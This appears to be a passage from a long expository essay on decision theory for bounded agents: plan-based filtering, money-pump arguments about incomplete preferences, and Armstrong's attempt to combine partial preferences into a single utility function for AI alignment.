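
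### Plans as filters

An agent can also limit what it considers by sticking to decisions it has already made. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for robots and other agents based on this idea. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting at one o'clock can concentrate on how to get there, and needn't consider anything that would make her miss it. A plan can leave details open, so a person can decide to buy a book this afternoon without deciding which card to pay with.

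In their design, new options come either from working out how to carry out a plan or from noticing something in the world. Each option then goes through two checks:

- A compatibility filter lets an option through for full deliberation if it fits the agent's existing plans.
- An override looks for signs that an option is worth considering even though it conflicts with those plans. If it finds one, the agent compares the option with its plan.

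Both checks must require much less computation than deliberation. The compatibility filter might test only for overlaps in time and place, which takes polynomial time in an important class of cases. It may then be "leaky", letting through some options that don't fit the plan, or "clogged", blocking some that do.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with a robot called Rosie, which has to fix a computer screen and brings a new picture tube. What it finds on arrival may be a reason to change its plan:

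| What Rosie finds | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube can be repaired | Reconsiders and repairs it | Gains less than the deliberation cost |
| The old tube can be repaired but won't last | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Wastes time |
| There is another spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Saves time |
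| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | Misses a small gain |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Saves more than it loses |

No setting of the override avoids all three bad results. As the override becomes more sensitive, the agent misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time. Bratman and colleagues point out that a perfect override would make deliberation pointless. If Rosie reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it could change its plan without deliberating.

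### When to reopen a plan

Bratman and colleagues don't specify what should trigger the override. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* reviews later attempts to do so, many of which use Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes. New holes appear as the agent moves, so it must decide whether to keep heading for the one it has chosen. In simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, agents that never reconsidered did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on reconsidering, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

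In Tileworld, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette used a rule that reopens the agent's plan when a new hole is worth enough extra points. The rule suits Tileworld, but most decisions don't come with points. Cariani objects to generalising it to reopen a plan whenever a new option is sufficiently better overall, because finding out how good an option is overall takes about as much work as deliberating.

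His own proposal is to compare single features that the agent can assess at almost no cost. The agent should reopen its plan if, for at least one such feature dᵢ,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. For a Tileworld agent, the features might be the value of a hole and how near it is. Suppose both thresholds are 3, and the agent is heading for a hole worth 4 points. A new hole worth 8 makes it deliberate, even if that hole is so far away that it then decides to carry on.

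This keeps the check quick, but it can miss an option that is moderately better in every way. For example, a hole worth 2 points more and 2 steps nearer passes neither threshold. Lower thresholds would catch it but would require more deliberation. Cariani leaves it to future simulations to compare the proposal with its rivals.

### Starting without a list of states

Savage assumed that the agent already has a set of states and a set of consequences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) starts instead from choices as people describe them, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google". Each choice is a short program built from basic actions and yes-or-no tests.

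Their main condition, called cancellation, compares two lists of choices. If both lists lead to the same actions the same number of times, however the tests turn out, then the agent can't like every choice in the first list at least as much as its counterpart in the second and like one of them strictly more. For example, suppose an investor can follow her broker by buying IBM if the broker recommends it and Google otherwise. If she likes this at least as much as always buying IBM, she must like always buying Google at least as much as buying Google when the broker recommends IBM and IBM otherwise. Both preferences mean that, without a recommendation, she likes Google at least as much as IBM.

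If an agent's preferences over programs satisfy suitable conditions, they have an expected-utility representation whose states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities are all derived from those preferences. The agent can leave some programs unranked, in which case the representation has a set of probability distributions or utility functions instead of a single one.

The approach can also represent agents that don't notice when two descriptions mean the same thing. In a study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% preferred radiation when they read how many patients survive, compared with 44% when they read the same figures as numbers of deaths. In Savage's theory, both descriptions refer to the same states, so the choice shouldn't change. Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests. An agent has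 to treat them alike only if its view of the world includes the rule that they are equivalent.

The agent still needs a list of tests, even though it doesn't need a list of states. Ten yes-or-no tests have 1,024 possible combinations of results. With only two basic actions, that allows 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, although the agent doesn't have to rank them all. The theory also doesn't explain why the investor thinks of asking a broker rather than an astrologer.

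### The regress

Choosing what to consider is itself a decision, and it can take more work than it saves. The model by Ho and colleagues finds the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles by making a plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 sets of obstacles and testing each plan in the full maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would take much less work. With 30 obstacles, there would be more than a billion sets. Ho and colleagues use the calculation as a standard for judging people's construals, and leave open how people find good ones.

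Icard and Goodman likewise say that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view. An agent needs the full network's answer to find out how much accuracy it would lose by ignoring Mary's lost gloves, and once it has that answer, it has no use for a smaller network. It could first consider whether the comparison is worth making, but that would take computation too, and so would deciding whether to consider it.

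Because of the regress, an agent can't deliberate about everything it leaves out. It could still leave things out sensibly, because something other than deliberation can select what it considers.

One answer is to build up the model while reasoning, without choosing it first. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, have the agent start from the variable it is asked about and trace its causes backwards one step at a time. At each step, the agent calculates the highest and lowest probabilities that are possible, whatever lies further back. Suppose it wants to know whether air pressure is more likely to be high or low tomorrow, and every day so far has been sunny:

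| How far back the agent has looked | Probability of high pressure tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Today's pressure | Between 10% and 90% |
| Yesterday's pressure, and today's sun | Between 35% and 88% |
| The day before yesterday's pressure, and two days of sun | Between 64% and 87% |

After three steps, high pressure is more likely whatever happened earlier, so the agent can stop without asking which days are relevant. This method handles the regress well when a few steps settle the question. If the answer stays close to 50%, or each variable has many causes, the agent may have to look much further back, and it still needs a rule for when to give up. The method also starts from a given question, so it wouldn't prompt John to ask about his bus.

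Filters that take little computation stop the regress in a different way. Rosie's override runs automatically and a fixed threshold determines the result, so Rosie doesn't have to decide whether to apply it. Pollock's database of values similarly counts any feature without an entry as zero, so the agent ignores most of the world without choosing to. But somebody has to set the thresholds and defaults, and how good they are depends on how well they suit the situations the agent meets.

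Habits can supply the variables an agent considers. Bratman holds that when an agent unreflectively reconsiders a plan, or unreflectively fails to, this is rational if it comes from a general habit that is reasonable to have, judged mainly by the habit's consequences. The agent needn't calculate those consequences each time. Icard and Goodman note that people seem to habitually add a new cause to their picture of a situation when they meet an apparent contradiction. This habit adds a missing variable only after something has visibly gone wrong. Habits of attention can also persist after they stop being useful, as when participants in a study by Shin and colleagues had learned to ignore an object's colour and then had to remember it.

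Evolution, a designer or a training process can also select the variables before the agent faces any decision. An animal that attends to movement, or a program with a well-chosen set of inputs, doesn't have to make that selection each time it acts. This ends the regress for the agent, but a designer faces the same problem of choosing what to include. Evolution and training avoid deliberation by trying many alternatives, but they can favour only what helped in the conditions where the trials took place.

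An agent can correct some of these choices later. Bratman and colleagues suggest that Rosie might raise its thresholds if it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation, and lower them if it notices too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment is harder, because an agent often cannot find out about a good option it never considered.

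## Does an agent lose by leaving options unranked?

An agent that considers only some variables, or whose preferences hold only in certain circumstances, leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is a defect. The main argument that it is a defect relies on a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. The strength of this argument depends partly on why the agent hasn't ranked the options.

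### Three reasons for a gap

An agent may hold values that it can't weigh against each other. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a woman who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche. She then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to the families of flood victims, but not of avalanche victims. She would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help her decide. So, like Ana with her two jobs, she has a gap in her preferences rather than a tie.

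Gaps matter in practice because of this insensitivity to small improvements. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that relabelling every tie as a gap would make an agent with complete preferences no easier to exploit. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly when examples like the grief counselling one reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that they needn't reveal any problem for rational choice.

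A second reason is that the agent doesn't know what it prefers. Cailloux and Destercke discuss an experiment about a polluted beach, which a town could clean completely for $750,000 a year or partly for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people named the cost at which they would find the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Such results suggest that many people have no settled preference to report, but they don't suggest that the values can't be compared. One proposed test for an unsettled preference is whether someone will pay a little to postpone the decision, which makes sense if they expect to learn or work out what they want.

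The third reason is that comparing the options takes too much computation. Bales and colleagues argue that finite agents can't have complete preferences, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and an agent can do only finitely many computations. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that an agent has complete preferences if it would rank any two options when it compared them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the sums. On this definition, a pair that the agent hasn't compared yet isn't a gap in its preferences.

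The analogy is weaker when comparing options is slow. A calculator adds quickly, while some compact sets of preferences take exponential time to apply.

### Two trades that lose a pound

Suppose a collector owns a painting and can't rank it against a violin. She prefers the painting (A) to the same painting and a pound less (A−). The violin (B) is unranked against both. A dealer offers her two trades:

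1. She can swap the painting for the violin.
2. She can then swap the violin for the painting, for a fee of £1.

Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she might accept both. She would then have the painting and be £1 poorer, even though she could have kept it without paying. If she had been indifferent between the painting and the violin, she would have refused to pay for the second trade.

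Bales and colleagues describe a version that can repeat forever. An agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for a slightly better option, B+, and then swaps B+ for A, losing ten dollars over a hundred rounds.

One reply is that the collector may make these trades but doesn't have to. If she tosses a coin each time, there is only a 1/4 chance that she accepts both. There is also a 1/4 chance that she accepts the first and refuses the second, in which case the dealer has merely exchanged a violin for a painting. Gustafsson agrees that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit anyone. But if the dealer keeps making offers, a collector who picks at random will eventually lose money, so she has a reason to want a better rule.

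### Keeping what you have

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) interprets a missing preference as a preference for keeping whatever one has. An agent might refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, and also refuse the opposite swap. Wentworth compares this agent to a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so both would accept an added topping, but one of them would veto either swap. Any consistent preferences over finitely many options can be represented by a committee like this. A collector who trades only when all her committee's members agree refuses the first trade and keeps her pound.

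However, the rule can make her miss a gain. Suppose the dealer offers the violin for her painting, and then offers to swap it back for the painting plus a pound. Making both trades would leave her with the painting and an extra pound, which she prefers to the painting alone. But she refuses the first trade, because she doesn't prefer the violin to the painting. Even if she accepted it planning to make the second, she would then keep the violin if she followed the rule.

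Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew the earlier claim and concluded that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The extra-pound example shows this for agents that always keep what they have, but agents with incomplete preferences can follow other rules.

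### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley found that none of them proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes complete preferences.

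A critic responded by proving a short theorem that applies to agents with a price for every possible switch between two worlds. If nobody can pump money from such an agent, its preferences contain no cycles. But as the critic acknowledged, an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When the collector swaps the painting for the violin, she turns down the painting, so she must later refuse an offer of the painting with a pound less. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred it to the violin.

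Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it predicts its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between C and D, and it prefers C to D. The rule would force the agent to choose D only if it forbade C for being worse than A. But then D is also worse than A, by transitivity, so an agent that had foreseen this would have kept A.

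Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a similar rule for whole plans. At each step, the agent takes the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and excludes any that were worse than another of them when both were still available. This rule also handles the offer of an extra pound. At the start, keeping the painting is worse than the plan that ends with the painting and a pound, so the collector accepts the first trade. She may then keep the violin or take the second trade.

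Petersen proves that agents following this rule neither accept a sure loss nor miss a sure gain. The result covers agents that repeatedly choose the plan that looks best at the time, and agents that work backwards from their predicted later choices. It also holds when events are uncertain, but for the first kind of agent, only if an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proofs require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is weaker than requiring transitivity.

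After the first trade, though, the collector behaves exactly as if she preferred the violin to the painting with a pound less. Petersen answers that the gap in her preferences remains, because she could have chosen either plan at the start. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely fills the gaps at the first step, but she doesn't lose the pound under either description.

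### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson rejects rules like these because they violate decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the collector holds the violin, she can no longer keep the painting without paying, so by this principle that lost option is irrelevant to her choice. She must choose between the violin and the painting with a pound less, and she prefers neither. Taking the painting therefore can't be irrational at that point, so her mistake must have been accepting the first trade.

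Gustafsson concludes that agents should take precautions. An agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything better. A collector who follows this principle keeps the painting in the original case. But the dealer can exploit the principle itself with four offers. The first three end the series if she accepts them:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What precaution requires |
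|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Painting, £1 poorer | Offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | Painting, £2 poorer | Offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | Violin | Offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | Violin, £1 poorer | Painting | Either |

The collector reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the violin and £1 less, which is worse than the violin, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the violin. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between the violin and the painting with £2 less, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the painting and £2 less, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the painting with £1 less. So she pays £1, although she could have kept the painting without paying by refusing all four offers.

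Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. If the collector refuses the violin at the third offer, she can't accept the violin and a pound less at the fourth, so she can safely refuse every offer. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He replies that the collector's only reason to rule out the violin and a pound less was that she could have had the violin for nothing, which is no longer possible by the fourth offer.

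Gustafsson says his argument doesn't depend on what the collector expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain she would refuse the last offer and seems to need no precautions. The argument does depend on separability, because without that principle it could be irrational for her to break her own rule.

The pump shows that, if Gustafsson's other assumptions hold, an agent with gaps of this kind can't both satisfy separability and be guaranteed to avoid such losses. It doesn't show which of the three to give up. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson says that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. This is right, but the wish can't by itself justify completing them either, because the agent could avoid money pumps by following the rule instead.

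Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will do. If an agent can reliably follow the rule, it avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires it to. The dispute also affects the case for von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those conditions assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### What the rule demands of a bounded agent

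The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies separability as the critical assumption. Gustafsson says his objection has nothing to do with poor memory, since a collector with perfect recall would still have no reason to refuse the second trade. But an agent does need some memory to follow the rule.

For the collector's two trades, one bit can record whether she has turned down the painting. Wentworth uses the same method to represent other preferences that depend on the past, splitting one state into several, much as a reward machine does. An agent with more options can keep a list of those it has turned down. It can delete any option that is worse than another on the list, because anything worse than the deleted option is also worse than the one that remains.

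Suppose an agent has independent preferences over 30 two-valued variables. At most 155,117,520 outcomes can all be unranked against each other, so the agent's list of options it has turned down never needs more than about 4.7 billion bits. That is less than a sixth of the space needed to store an arbitrary ranking. Real lists would be far shorter. An agent that turned down 100 options a day for 80 years would need at most 11 megabytes.

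Comparisons are a bigger problem, because the agent has to check whether each new option is worse than something on its list. With independent variables, each check takes 30 steps. But if the agent's preferences form a CP-net, each check is an instance of the dominance problem, which is NP-hard even when the network has no cycles. The rule may then require the same comparisons that the agent lacked the computing power to make.

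Following the rule also takes foresight, and thirty offers that the agent can accept or refuse may lead to more than a billion sequences of choices. If the collector doesn't foresee everything, the rule can leave her with no permitted option. Suppose she swaps the painting for the violin, and somebody then steals the violin. The dealer offers to sell her the painting for either £1 or £2, and her only other option is to leave with nothing, which is the worst of the three. All three are worse than keeping the painting, which she turned down earlier, so the rule needs an exception for such cases.

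### Expected utility without completeness

A single utility function can't represent two options as unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But much of expected utility theory still holds without completeness, the assumption that an agent ranks every pair of options.

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable versions of the other conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever of two gambles the agent prefers. It may also give one gamble a higher expected utility than another when the agent hasn't ranked the two.

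In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly, gaps included. For gambles p and q over finitely many outcomes,

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where U is the set and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. This works like Wentworth's committee, because p has to be at least as good as q according to every member.

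The theorem assumes transitivity, independence and a form of continuity under which preferences carry over to limits. (The earlier form of continuity, which required some gamble to be exactly as good as any intermediate outcome, would rule out many gaps.) Independence implies that the ranking of p and q depends only on the differences between their probabilities, and we can treat each list of differences as a point in space. By transitivity, adding two improvements gives another improvement, so the improvements form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone include its boundary. Such a cone consists of all the points that pass every test in some list of linear tests, where each test is whether p has at least as much expected utility as q under a particular utility function.

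*Money-Pump Arguments* takes an example from Aumann's paper. Someone likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee, and has to choose between cocoa and a gamble on tea or coffee. Suppose this person has two utility functions. Both give tea 1 and coffee 0, but one gives cocoa 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8. The person prefers the gamble if the chance of tea is above 80% and cocoa if it is below 60%. Between those figures the functions disagree, so the person leaves the options unranked. Averaging the two functions gives cocoa 0.7. The average respects all the person's preferences, as in Aumann's theorem, but it also ranks gambles that the person leaves unranked.

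The same set of utility functions can represent different kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. The two functions might stand for values that the person can't weigh against each other, or for two guesses about a single preference. Blume and colleagues suggest that a set of utility functions may reflect a person's lack of confidence in their tastes, perhaps because they haven't had time to think them through. For an agent with limited computation, using a set can make the problem worse, because checking ten utility functions takes about ten times as much work as checking one, and some preferences need infinitely many.

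### Rules for choosing under uncertainty

When the agent knows what each option leads to, the usual rule is that it may choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. Uncertainty makes this harder. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which someone tosses a coin to decide which of two items goes in which of two boxes, and then adds some money to the right-hand box. For the collector, the possibilities are:

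| | Painting in right box | Violin in right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right box | Painting and £1 | Violin and £1 |
| Take left box | Violin | Painting |

Under prospectism, Hare's preferred theory, she must take the right box. Prospectism permits an option only if it maximises expected utility under some way of completing the agent's preferences. Suppose one completion gives the painting 10 and the violin 5, another reverses these numbers, and a pound adds 1. The right box then has an expected utility of 8.5 and the left box 7.5 under both. The right box also has the higher expected utility under every other completion, so the left box is not permitted.

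Bales and colleagues disagree. They defend the principle of Competitiveness, which permits an option if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out. Whichever way the coin landed, the collector is choosing between the painting and the violin, and adding a pound to one doesn't make it better than the other, so Competitiveness permits her to take either box.

They also argue that prospectism is too sensitive to exact probabilities. If the painting goes in the right box only when a die lands on six, prospectism permits either box, because some completions value the painting so highly that its higher chance of being in the left box outweighs the pound. If completions can make the difference in value arbitrarily large, even a slight departure from equal chances has this effect. The objection is weaker if the agent's set of utility functions limits the difference.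 With only the two completions above, the collector must take the right box whenever the chance that it contains the painting is between 40% and 60%.

Competitiveness also has a drawback. The collector prefers the painting and a pound to the painting, and the violin and a pound to the violin. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, she must prefer an equal chance of the two better outcomes to an equal chance of the two worse ones. So if her preferences fit Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem, Competitiveness allows her to take a gamble she considers strictly worse. Bales and colleagues avoid this by denying that the probabilities of the outcomes determine what an agent may choose, which is a large concession.

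Hare's other theory, deferentialism, permits either box, because a fully informed collector would see nothing wrong with either. Deferentialism satisfies Competitiveness but conflicts with a stronger version, which requires the agent to choose a competitive option when only some options are competitive. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss the same kind of case in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

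### When the gap comes from cost

Suppose the collector could rank the painting and the violin, but only after a week of thought. By Gustafsson's definition, she has no gap. But until she has done that thinking, she is in the same position as someone with a gap. An extra pound doesn't help her decide, and the dealer's two trades can cost her a pound.

She can protect herself from the money pump without completing her ranking. Thornley's rule only requires her to notice that having the painting and a pound less is worse than just having the painting, which is obvious. So the money pump is a poor reason for her to spend a week comparing the painting with the violin.

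An agent has more reason to think over two unranked options if one might be worth much more to her than the other. If the difference is £100 and she picks at random, she loses £50 on average compared with choosing the better option, so thinking it over is worthwhile if it costs her less than £50. Someone whose values can't be compared doesn't face this loss, because neither option is better for them. Someone who doesn't know their own preference may also face it, but they might need new experience rather than more thought.

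A dealer could also build a money pump from comparisons that are hard to make. Instead of offering the painting minus a pound, the dealer might offer a bundle of goods that is worse than the painting but would take the collector a week to recognize as worse. If she had to answer today, Thornley's rule wouldn't protect her in practice, but neither would a complete ranking that took a week to apply.

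## Can partial preferences be assembled into one utility function?

An agent can act on partial preferences without filling in the gaps, but some AI safety researchers want to fill them in so that an AI system acting for a person has a single clear statement of what that person wants. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong began a programme for turning one person's partial preferences into a utility function over all possible worlds. He uses "world" to mean a universe with its whole history, so the function would have to rank far more worlds than anyone could list.

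### Looking inside the mind

Armstrong doesn't rely on behaviour alone to find out what people want. In 2018, he and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour fits too many explanations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out that people are trying to get what they like least.

Armstrong looks instead for comparisons in people's mental models. Someone who avoids a dark alley for fear of a mugging is comparing two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Each comparison has a weight that measures its strength. A researcher would collect many comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would then raise or lower the weights.

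Armstrong chose a utility function as the end product because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preference if an agent can modify itself. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach could lead to safe AI.

### Three definitions of a partial preference

Armstrong's first definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, resembles von Wright's ceteris paribus preferences. It splits a world into a foreground y and a background z. Preferring y⁺ to y⁻ means that

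(y⁺, z) ≻ (y⁻, z) for every background z.

This definition matches each world in one set with exactly one world in another. It can express "I would rather be rich than poor", but not "the more people smile, the better", because that would require ranking three or more worlds with the same background, and the definition compares only two.

The second definition uses a preorder, a transitive relation that may leave pairs unranked. A preorder can rank worlds by any number of smiles. But it also allows branches, loops and almost any mixture of them, so Armstrong needed a complicated procedure to turn a preorder into numbers.

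The third, in *Toy model piece #4*, uses a rule that turns each world it applies to into a slightly worse one and never turns two different worlds into the same one. For "n+1 people are better than n", the rule removes one person. Applying it repeatedly gives a chain of worlds with ten people, nine, eight and so on down to none. The rule also avoids having to combine every population with every background, which helps because an idyllic village couldn't have the 10²⁰ people that a civilisation spread across the stars might have.

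One commenter pointed out that such a rule can't express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, because it would have to turn the apple world into two different worlds. Armstrong replied that he would treat this as two partial preferences. This keeps each preference simple but leaves more to do when combining them. Another commenter asked why he didn't use preorders made only of separate chains and loops. Armstrong agreed that this was equivalent, but found the rule closer to what people seem to have in mind.

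### From comparisons to numbers

At first, Armstrong turned each partial preference into its own utility function and added these together. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* shows why this fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with weight 1. Each comparison adds ½ to the better option and subtracts ½ from the worse one. A is better in two comparisons, so it scores 1. B is better in three and worse in one, so it also scores 1, although the person directly prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to a sixth option, B would score higher than A.

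Armstrong's replacement treats a preference's weight as the gap in utility that it asks for. If each preference compares one pair, the method chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ·(wᵢ − [U(betterᵢ) − U(worseᵢ)])²,

where wᵢ is the weight of preference i. In the example, A and B can't be 1 apart, B and C 1 apart, and A and C also 1 apart. The best compromise puts A 2/3 above B and B 2/3 above C, which makes the gap between A and C 4/3.

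A small case shows what the method does with gaps and loops. Suppose four worlds differ only in whether a tenant rents a studio or a flat with one, two or three bedrooms, each dearer than the last. The tenant prefers one bedroom to a studio and three bedrooms to two, both with weight 1. Nothing connects the two pairs, so Armstrong's method gives each pair an average utility of 0. The table shows the result, and how it changes as the tenant adds further preferences:

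| Preferences | Studio | One bedroom | Two bedrooms | Three bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also two bedrooms over one | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Also studio over three bedrooms, weight ½ | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| The same, weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, weight 2 | 0.64 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.64 |

The last preference creates a loop, so no utility function can satisfy all four. The tenant finds each extra bedroom worth its price, but thinks the largest flat costs too much compared with the studio. If the objection to the largest flat is weak, the method still ranks that flat above the studio, but the utility gap for each extra bedroom shrinks from 1 to 0.3. If all four preferences are equally strong, every flat gets the same utility. If the objection is any stronger than the other three preferences, the order reverses and the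 function contradicts those three.

### What the method adds

The tenant's first two preferences rank only two of the six pairs of flats, but the utility function in the first row of the table ranks all six. It ranks the two-bedroom flat equal to the studio and below the one-bedroom flat, although the tenant said nothing about either pair.

A commenter raised the same problem with higher stakes. Someone might want more social connection in a world where everyone's needs are met, and a better safety net in a world of extreme poverty. If nothing connects the two preferences, the good worlds and the bad worlds get the same average utility. Armstrong replied that the person would also have a preference for meeting everyone's needs, which would connect them. That works if the questioner thinks to ask about that preference. When someone else asked why unconnected groups should have equal averages,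 Armstrong answered that nothing in the preferences distinguishes the groups. But having no information about which group is better doesn't show that they are equally good, just as a gap in someone's preferences isn't a tie.

In *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, David Holmes worked out how much the method has to add. If every preference states an exact gap, a utility function fits them all only when the gaps around every loop add up to zero. If they do, each unconnected group of outcomes after the first leaves one number free. For example, if ten two-valued variables describe a table, "round beats square by 1" joins the 1,024 possible tables into 512 pairs and leaves 511 numbers free. A similar statement about the wood reduces this to 255. Once every variable has such a statement, no free numbers are left, and the utility function is a sum of ten separate terms. If two features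 interact, as health and wealth did in Bacchus and Grove's example, the person has to say so separately.

Holmes also worried that the result depends on how finely we divide the world. Suppose we split the studio into two worlds that differ only in where a picture hangs, and the tenant has an extremely weak preference between them. Armstrong replied by treating such weak preferences as separate partial preferences with very low weights, which keeps the gap between the two studios tiny. But under his later method, both studios still count towards their group's average. In the first row of the table, their utilities become about −0.33 and the one-bedroom flat's becomes 0.67, so the one-bedroom flat now ranks above the three-bedroom flat.

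The numbers also come from how strong feelings are rather than from choices between gambles. The second row implies that the tenant finds two bedrooms exactly as good as an equal chance of one or three, which the tenant might deny. One commenter suggested asking about gambles instead, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does. Holmes pointed out that this would leave more to fill in, because two unconnected groups would then need a common scale as well as a common zero.

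### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Armstrong could avoid relying on strengths by using only the order in which each consideration ranks the options. But combining these rankings by majority vote can produce a loop, as it can in elections. Suppose someone ranks three flats, from best to worst, as A, B, C on price, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on location. Then A beats B on price and location, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and location.

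In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) study this problem for many kinds of relations, drawn as graphs with an arrow for each comparison. Keeping every arrow that appears in any of the graphs can produce a graph that isn't transitive. If one graph has only an arrow from x to y and another has only an arrow from y to z, the combined graph has no arrow from x to z. We could add the missing arrow, but if the combined graph contains a loop, adding arrows can't remove it.

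Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, which always copies one particular ranking, can meet all of these conditions:

- It always turns complete, transitive rankings into another complete, transitive ranking.
- If every ranking puts x above y, so does the result.
- How the result ranks x and y depends only on how the original rankings order x and y.

Endriss and Grandi extend this to many other kinds of graph. Under some conditions, the only possible rules are oligarchies, which keep an arrow exactly when all the original graphs in a fixed group contain it. Under slightly stronger conditions, the only possible rules are dictatorships.

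An oligarchy that includes every graph works like Wentworth's committee, which makes a change only if all its members agree. Such an oligarchy always combines preorders into another preorder, but it would be useless for Armstrong's purpose. The tenant's two original preferences have no comparison in common, so the result would include neither.

Armstrong's method avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up the third condition. In the example with options A to E, C and D tie if the person never compares A with C. Once the person says that A beats C by 1, C moves above D, although nobody compared C with D. Holmes defends using strengths partly because they offer a way around the theorem. But all the weights must be on one scale, so the person has to judge whether a fear of muggings is stronger than a wish for a bigger flat, and by how much.

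Another response is to keep a set of utility functions, as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem. Aryal (2025) describes such sets geometrically in *Coordinate-free utility theory*. For the tenant's original preferences, the set would include every function that ranks one bedroom above a studio and three bedrooms above two. These functions disagree about the other four pairs, so those pairs remain unranked.

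### Is one utility function the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers shouldn't aim for a single utility function even if they could build one. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function records the result but leaves out the reasons. People may also have values they can't put on a common scale. Since preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to match them.

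They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. They accept learning a single reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. For incomplete preferences, they suggest tools such as CP-nets and utilities that are ranges rather than single numbers.

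Armstrong also expects people's preferences to be contradictory and incomplete, and he wants a utility function that is adequate rather than elegant. The main disagreement is about whether somebody should complete the preferences in advance. His argument from stability would be stronger if agents with incomplete preferences tended to complete them anyway, as *Why Not Subagents?* claims, but Thornley's and Petersen's rules let such agents avoid money pumps without doing so.

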